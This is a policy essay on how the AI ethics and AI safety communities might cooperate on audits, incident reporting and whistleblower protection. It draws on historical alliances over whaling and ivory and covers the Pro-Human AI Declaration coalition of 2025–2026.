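None of the proposals had much visible effect on the dispute. By Roytburg and Miller's count, researchers still mostly wrote papers within their own field. Baum's new factions never caught on, and people still say "near-term" and "long-term". This is perhaps partly because most of the writers worked at institutes concerned with catastrophic risk or the long-term future, and the best-known critics of that work in AI ethics did not join them. The proposals also treated the division mainly as a disagreement over research priorities. A better classification of research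 topics could not address the anger over Google pushing out Gebru, which happened between the third and fourth papers.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 comes closer to what Stix and Maas wanted. It regulates both hiring software and the most capable general-purpose models, so each community got something. Stix had earlier coordinated the European Commission's expert group on AI, so the idea may have reached lawmakers through personal contact as well as through papers, but they mostly arrived at this combination by ordinary bargaining.

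### Rules both AI communities can back

Audits, incident reporting and whistleblower protection are the most promising rules for the AI ethics and AI safety communities to agree on. Unlike open release or licensing, they don't force either community to give up something it values.

| Rule | Why AI ethics would want it | Why AI safety would want it |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Companies may miss or hide biased errors | Companies may miss or hide dangerous abilities |
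| Incident reporting | People harmed need evidence to get redress | Small failures can warn of larger ones |
| Whistleblower protection | Google pushed out its own critics | Staff may be the only people who see a dangerous model in time |

The best evidence that audits work comes from AI ethics. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Gebru tested commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. The software was wrong for up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. When Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test about a year later, the companies named in the first audit had cut their error rates for darker-skinned women by at least 17 percentage points.

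Laws on audits have done less well. New York City has required yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, but researchers who checked 391 employers found that only 18 had published one. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their software. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but does not require them to be audited.

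Some AI ethics advocates object to audits much as Animal People Forum objects to humane culls. They would prefer no face recognition at all, and an audit that makes it fairer may also make police surveillance work better. Safety campaigners who want to ban superintelligence could object for similar reasons to certifying that a lab had built it responsibly. But after the 2020 protests over the murder of George Floyd, IBM stopped selling general-purpose face recognition, and Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales to police. Audits had given critics evidence against the technology, so in this case they probably made it less respectable.

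Lawmakers have moved faster on incident reporting. Under California's law, developers of the most powerful models must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, sets a 72-hour limit and takes effect in January 2027.

For AI ethics, the definition of a reportable incident matters more than the reporting deadline. California's definition includes deaths from loss of control and catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cost more than $1 billion. A wrongful arrest or a biased hiring system would not count. The EU's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so discrimination can count. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to report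 such incidents since August 2025. But most discrimination comes from particular uses, such as hiring, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for those uses.

Under a broad definition, regulators could receive thousands of minor reports and miss the alarming one. To reduce this risk, they could set short deadlines for reporting deaths and loss of control and longer ones for everything else. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that began in 2020, already lists physical accidents beside cases of discrimination. But it relies heavily on news stories, so it misses incidents that companies keep quiet.

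People in both AI ethics and AI safety have called for whistleblower protection. After Google pushed out Gebru and Mitchell, a group of Google workers asked legislators in 2021 to protect AI researchers who speak up. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking companies not to punish staff who raise concerns. The letter listed risks ranging from "further entrenchment of existing inequalities" to human extinction, so readers from either community could find a reason to support it.

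California's law would not have helped Gebru. It protects employees whose job involves managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of that law. Her paper reported neither. The state's older whistleblower law covers reports of illegal conduct, which she had not alleged. The EU's general whistleblower law is broader, and since August 2026 it has covered reports of any breach of the AI Act, including the parts on discrimination.

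Safety advocates would lose little by supporting the broader version in America. If a company can fire a researcher for writing about bias, that researcher will probably also hesitate to write about loss of control.

### The association as a meeting place

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI is the most deliberate attempt to give the two communities a shared institution. It held its first conference in Paris in February 2025 and its second there a year later. Roytburg and Miller, whose study appeared in the association's proceedings, describe its community as "explicitly positioned at the intersection of safety, ethics, and alignment".

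It gives AI safety researchers a peer-reviewed conference and AI ethics researchers a place to send work that they want safety researchers to read. The 2026 proceedings run to more than 660 pages. Roytburg and Miller also found that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the links between the fields. Networks of researchers are usually this lopsided, but it means that a few dozen papers with authors from both communities could add many new connections.

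The association's origins may put off the people it most needs. Stuart Russell, who led its founding, advised on the pause letter, and the Future of Life Institute is one of its funders. Someone who signed the reply to the letter could see the association as belonging to the other side. The organisers of the DC Cat Count dealt with a similar problem by having the Smithsonian lead the outdoor research. The association could likewise let AI ethics researchers choose half the programme, and take money from a foundation such as Ford or MacArthur.

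A good measure of whether it is working is how many authors in its proceedings have also published at the main AI ethics conferences, and how many are writing with someone from the other field for the first time. It could also produce something people can adopt, as the much smaller Vancouver forum did in two days. A standard incident form covering both wrongful arrests and escaped AI agents would be a good start, because regulators in California, New York and Brussels now collect reports under different definitions.

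## Campaigning together against a common opponent

Groups that can't agree on a rule may still want to stop the same things. In 1988, Callicott urged environmentalists and animal advocates to fight their common enemies. Sociologists' studies of many such alliances help explain why some last longer.

### When alliances form and last

*Social movement coalitions* (Van Dyke and Amos, 2017) reviews research on alliances between campaign groups and identifies five conditions that help them form. It helps if people in the groups already know one another, if the groups have leaders or staff who can represent them at joint meetings, if their beliefs and identities are compatible, if they have money and time to spare, and if political events give them a reason to act.

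Personal ties between organisations often depend on a few people who belong to several of them. Earlier joint work and the contacts of five activists explain which groups joined Win Without War, an American coalition against the Iraq war. Feminist groups in Berlin never backed a strike by day care workers, because nobody in those groups had the connections to make the strikers' case.

A shared threat can unite people who normally keep apart. Chapters of the National Organization for Women in Cleveland had divided along class lines, but they worked together when anti-abortion activists tried to close local clinics. But an alliance that depends on a threat may not outlast it. One American anti-war coalition dissolved after Democrats won the White House, because many of its members had blamed the war on Republicans.

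An alliance can also end when an issue its members had ignored becomes important. Feminists for Life, which opposes abortion, campaigned with other feminists against domestic violence in the early 1970s. After the Supreme Court's *Roe v. Wade* decision made abortion a central feminist cause, the group struggled to find partners.

Members of a loose alliance can have different beliefs. In the late nineteenth century, American farmers, temperance campaigners and consumer advocates all fought for pure food. The farmers feared big business in the East, the temperance campaigners thought bad food gave people a taste for alcohol, and the consumer advocates thought women had a duty to protect their households. Jeffrey Haydu, who studied the campaign, concluded that these different reasons helped broaden it. Van Dyke and Amos think groups need more in common when they meet often and plan events together.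 According to the Public Welfare Foundation's *Coalition Conditions for Success* (2025), single-issue alliances may suit quick campaigns better than long-term work.

Researchers are better at explaining alliances after they form than at predicting them. Van Dyke and Amos report that groups join alliances to gain resources they lack, but also that alliances are more common when resources are plentiful. They also found few studies of right-wing alliances, a gap that matters for AI, where conservatives have become important allies.

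### Whaling

Whalers killed nearly three million whales in the twentieth century and left only a few hundred Antarctic blue whales. Conservationists feared extinctions, while welfare groups objected that a whale could take many minutes to die after an explosive harpoon hit it. The Animal Welfare Institute, an American charity, began a "Save the Whales" campaign in 1971, and Greenpeace activists first put their boats between whalers and whales in 1975.

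Some people worked on both sides of the alliance. Sidney Holt, a fisheries scientist, advised the International Whaling Commission (IWC), through which governments regulate whaling, on sustainable catch limits. He later worked with the International Fund for Animal Welfare (IFAW). In 1982 the IWC voted 25 to 7 to set commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 season.

The campaigners had not agreed on what should happen if the whales recovered. The IWC's scientists devised a cautious formula for new catch limits, and the chair of its scientific committee resigned in 1993 because governments would not adopt it. Norway, which had formally objected to the ban, resumed commercial whaling that year. It has typically killed around 500 minke whales a year from a population of more than 100,000, which is too few to threaten the species. But Norwegian researchers found that about 18% of the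 whales did not die at once, which would mean about 90 slow deaths a year. A conservationist could therefore accept a hunt that a welfare advocate has good reason to reject.

The difference became public in 2010, when the IWC's chair proposed letting Japan, Norway and Iceland hunt legally for ten years in return for smaller catches. Greenpeace, WWF and the Pew Environment Group listed the terms on which they could support a deal, including an end to whaling in the Southern Ocean. IFAW and Humane Society International opposed legalising any commercial whaling. The deal might appeal to someone who wants fewer whales to die, but accepting it would mean approving a practice that others consider wrong in itself.

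The talks failed and the ban stayed in force. Lifting it requires a three-quarters majority, so groups that disagree about limited whaling can still defend the ban together. When Japan left the IWC in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters, groups on both sides of that disagreement condemned the move.

### Ivory

The alliance against ivory was weaker because its members disagreed about the remedy from the start. Africa had about 1.3 million elephants in 1979 and about 600,000 ten years later, mostly because of poaching. Welfare groups wanted to end the ivory trade. WWF at first doubted that a ban was wise, since legal sales helped pay for conservation in southern Africa, but it supported one in 1989. In his 1993 book *At the Hand of Man*, the journalist Raymond Bonner argued that conservation groups changed their minds partly because they feared losing donors to rivals with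 a simpler message.

That October, the governments that belong to CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species, voted to ban the international commercial trade in ivory. But elephant numbers were increasing in some southern African countries, whose governments wanted to sell their stocks of ivory and spend the money on conservation. CITES members let them sell about 50 tonnes to Japan in 1999 and about 100 tonnes to Japan and China in 2008. WWF accepted the 2008 sale as part of a deal that barred those countries from proposing another for nine years, while IFAW campaigned against the sale.

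Part of this disagreement was about facts. Solomon Hsiang and Nitin Sekar estimated in 2016 that the sale to Japan and China had increased the illegal killing of elephants by about 66%. Other statisticians found no such jump in the same records, and rising incomes in China could explain some of the increase in poaching. Better evidence might have persuaded WWF to oppose all sales, but someone who thinks it wrong to kill elephants for ornaments would have opposed them whatever the evidence showed.

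Conservation and animal welfare groups came back together when the threat to elephants returned. Poachers killed about 100,000 elephants between 2010 and 2012, and both pressed China to close its legal ivory market, which it did at the end of 2017. In 2018 WWF, IFAW and TRAFFIC, a network that monitors wildlife trade, recruited internet companies to keep illegal wildlife products off their sites.

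In both campaigns, the allies had put off deciding whether people may kill or sell some animals once the species is safe, and they had to face that question as populations recovered. The whaling alliance coped better, probably because commercial whaling could not resume without a large majority vote. Southern African governments twice won enough votes to reopen the ivory trade, and each time groups had to take a side.

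### The fight over state AI laws

In May 2025 Republicans in the US House of Representatives added a clause to a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Congress had passed few AI laws of its own, so the clause threatened most of the rules that the AI ethics or AI safety communities had won or hoped to win. Colorado had a law against discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring, and California's legislature was considering a bill on catastrophic risks that became law in September.

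An unusual mixture of people and groups opposed the clause. Amba Kak, co-director of the AI Now Institute, testified against it before a House committee, and the Future of Life Institute opposed it too. So did civil rights groups, unions, 40 state attorneys general from both parties, 17 Republican governors and Steve Bannon, President Trump's first-term strategist. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause.

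The vote makes the campaign look stronger than it was. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who wanted to protect musicians from AI imitations, had negotiated a weaker five-year version of the clause and then abandoned it. After that, the clause was going to fail, and few senators wanted to vote for it. But the campaign helped make supporting it embarrassing.

This was a loose alliance of the kind Haydu described. Nobody had to sign a common programme, and each group could defend the state laws it liked. A conservative who wanted to keep a law on child safety didn't have to approve of Colorado's law on discrimination. Like the defenders of the whaling ban, the alliance also had the advantage of only having to stop a change.

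In AI Now Institute's *Why the AI Moratorium's Defeat May Signal a New Political Era*, Kak welcomed the broader coalition but said, "It's easy for all of us to agree on what we don't want." She thought the harder question was what they did want.

Opponents of state AI laws tried again late in 2025, seeking to add a similar clause to a defence bill. When that failed, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, so the allies still faced the threat that had brought them together.

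### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

In January 2026 the Future of Life Institute tried to answer Kak's harder question. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026) describes how it brought about 90 people to a New Orleans hotel without telling them who else was coming. The guests included church leaders, conservative academics, union officials and the progressives who had persuaded Bernie Sanders to run for president.

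The institute's co-founder Max Tegmark had held a trial meeting in Manhattan and spent months talking to people such as Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, who helped to draft the text but couldn't attend. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) describes several drafting workshops before the meeting that ratified the text. By contrast, most signatories of the 2023 pause letter first saw it when the institute asked them to sign.

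The institute also invited nobody from AI companies. Its staff had noticed that corporate interests tended to dominate other events on AI. Sam Altman and Elon Musk had endorsed an earlier set of principles that the institute drew up in 2017.

Even the least popular position at New Orleans had the support of 94% of those present, so at most about five people opposed it. The institute chose whom to invite, which makes the agreement less impressive. But Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Bannon's programme who attended, was surprised by how quickly people agreed.

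*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) contains 33 principles. The table sorts some of them by who had the most reason to want them, although many signatories wanted several.

| Group | Principles |
|---|---|
| AI safety advocates | No superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it; an off-switch for powerful systems; no systems that can copy themselves or resist shutdown |
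| AI ethics researchers and consumer advocates | Legal liability for developers; people's control over their personal data; no undue company influence over the rules; labels on AI-generated content |
| Unions and progressives | Shared economic benefits; no AI monopolies; democratic decisions about large changes to work |
| Parents, teachers and religious groups | No exploitation of children's emotional attachment; protection for family and faith communities; no legal personhood for AI |

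The most important omission is discrimination, which none of the 33 principles mentions. Critics had complained loudly about the same gap in the pause letter. Perhaps the drafters thought conservatives would refuse to sign a text about bias, or perhaps nobody at the meeting insisted on including it.

The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the largest American union federation, found the principles incomplete. It supported only "the spirit" of them and attached its own statement, which opposes discriminatory uses of AI and calls for stronger labour rights and copyright protection. It also warned, as many AI ethics researchers do, against accepting AI adoption as inevitable. This is a sensible way to join an alliance without endorsing its whole programme.

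### Who signed

By December 2026 the Declaration's signatories included 313 organisations and 908 individual names, a few of them duplicates. The organisations Hardin lists include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the consumer group Public Citizen, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Progressive Democrats of America. Staff of PauseAI and ControlAI, which both campaign against the race to build superintelligence, signed as individuals. So did Mustafa Suleyman, a senior AI executive at Microsoft, although the institute had kept companies out of the drafting.

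Meredith Whittaker is the most significant signatory for relations between AI ethics and AI safety. She co-founded the AI Now Institute, and in 2023 she had attacked Geoffrey Hinton for failing to support Timnit Gebru. Other signatories who work on present harms include Meetali Jain, director of Tech Justice Law, and Darío Maestro, legal director of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project.

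The two best-known AI ethics institutes, AI Now and Gebru's DAIR, were much less visible. Neither Hardin's announcement nor Nguyen's report names them among the supporters, and neither institute seems to have explained its position in public. AI Now had its own programme, having helped launch the People's AI Action Plan in July 2025 as an alternative to Trump's AI policy. Gebru had long regarded the Future of Life Institute's ideas as dangerous. These are plausible reasons for staying away, but a small institute may also decline to sign a statement because it has other work.

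DAIR might have found one passage of the Declaration surprisingly agreeable. The preamble condemns "an influential fringe" that wants to alter or replace humanity, which describes some of the transhumanists whom Gebru and Émile Torres put in their TESCREAL bundle. Gebru traces the institute's worries about extinction to the same bundle, yet the institute had joined religious conservatives in attacking part of it.

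### The Assembly and the superintelligence bill

On 15 September 2026 the institute hosted the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. Several hundred people attended, and Sanders and Bannon both spoke. Curi (2026) reported in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* that both attacked the power of the technology industry and wanted stronger safeguards.

Sanders and Bannon disagreed about nearly everything that came next. Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with China's president, Xi Jinping, to pause advanced AI. Bannon wanted to "quarantine" American AI from China and cut off China's supply of chips. According to *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026), he also told the Assembly that Congress was too slow and that the president should act alone. A treaty would need China's cooperation, which Bannon's plan would make harder to get.

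The day after the Assembly, Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act the same month. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligence and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

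The Declaration's principle on superintelligence is much easier to support than the bill. Someone can agree that nobody should build superintelligence until it is safe and still reject a new federal department, as many conservatives would. The definition of "precursor" also determines which existing products become illegal, a question the Declaration's drafters could leave open. In November Casar said a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI was a priority for the next Congress. A narrower bill may attract more Republicans, but it would give AI ethics researchers less because it would not address systems already in use.

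The alliance has also become more formal. More than 50 organisations launched the Pro-Human AI Coalition on the day of the Assembly, according to Project Liberty's *50+ Leading Organizations Launch Coalition for Pro-Human AI* (2026). The coalition has its own chief executive and plans joint work on policy, campaign messages and the design of AI systems. Van Dyke and Amos's review suggests that partners who work this closely need more in common than people who only sign the same document.

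### After the midterm elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that AI had probably decided few votes outside some local contests, but that campaign groups favouring AI safety had done well and the industry's groups had done badly. Strong AI legislation became much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature.

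The anti-war coalition fell apart after its side won the White House, and Democrats might similarly lose interest in allies like Bannon once they control Congress in January. But the alliance is more useful to them than it would be if they also held the presidency, because Trump can veto their bills. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so Democrats would need many Republican votes, and Bannon's followers may be able to influence those Republicans or Trump himself.

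The election also reopens the question of discrimination. Democrats who write an AI bill may want to include rules against biased hiring or policing software, which would please AI ethics groups but could lose Republican votes. The Declaration doesn't discuss discrimination, so its signatories have no agreed position, and the issue could become for this alliance what abortion was for Feminists for Life.

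### What a broad alliance costs

The Declaration's principles include some definite demands, such as criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm. Others are loose enough to support the common objection that people with so little in common can agree only on vague statements. Nearly everyone opposes AI "monopolies", for example, but a socialist senator and a conservative podcaster might choose very different ways to prevent them.

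The institute's poll has the same weakness. Of the 1,004 likely voters surveyed, 80% preferred human control with strong limits, and only 10% preferred fast, lightly regulated AI. The institute commissioned the poll, and the choice was easy. The results suggest that politicians can safely support the principles, but not that voters would accept the drawbacks of a pause or agree on who should enforce it.

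A more serious problem may be that the alliance drives away the researchers whom AI safety has most offended. Many prominent AI ethics researchers are women, people of colour or LGBTQ, and some will see evangelical leaders and a former Trump strategist as a threat to their rights. Working with these figures on AI could make them more respectable. A gay researcher may also find the drafters' hope that AI tools will "strengthen families" ominous, even if a church leader finds it welcoming. Whittaker signed alongside Bannon, so the alliance doesn't put off everyone, but we can't tell from one prominent signature how many others stayed away.

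Money adds to the problem. Van Dyke and Amos found that a rich partner may try to control an alliance, or that poorer partners may suspect it of doing so. The Ogoni people of Nigeria, for example, played down their demand for autonomy and stressed pollution to win the help of groups such as Greenpeace. The institute convened the meeting in New Orleans, hosted the Assembly and planned to spend up to $8 million on advertising, as much as the Humanity AI foundations gave in their first round of shared grants. An AI ethics group could reasonably fear that it would have to play down discrimination.

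AI safety organisations also have links with conservatives that some researchers will distrust. The New York Times' *From Indiana to Idaho, a Backlash Against A.I. Gathers Momentum* (2026) reports that Humans First, a conservative group chaired by the former Tea Party leader Amy Kremer, began as an offshoot of the Center for AI Safety. Coalition researchers would see such a group as a useful bridge because it has contacts on both sides. A sceptic could see it as evidence that AI safety organisations create their own grassroots allies. Kremer says she got involved because of the harm done by unregulated social media, and many parents would give the same reason.

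Much of this objection assumes that the Declaration was meant to win over AI ethics scholars. The institute seems to have cared more about unions and churches, whose millions of members matter to politicians. Weingarten told Nguyen that her union could put only limited pressure on lawmakers by itself and would be more effective beside other unions, religious groups and some conservatives. Leaving out discrimination may have been a good choice for building that kind of coalition, but it was a bad one for reconciling AI ethics with AI safety, because it repeated a mistake that critics had already pointed out.

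The campaign over state laws included both Kak and Bannon because neither had to approve of the other's reasons or sign the other's document. Defenders of state laws could work together this way again if Congress or the courts threaten those laws, with AI Now protecting rules on discrimination and the Future of Life Institute protecting rules on catastrophic risk. Passing a new law is harder because someone has to decide what goes into it. The institute could ask AI Now to draft a clause on discrimination for the next bill, then see which of the institute's conservative allies would still support the bill.
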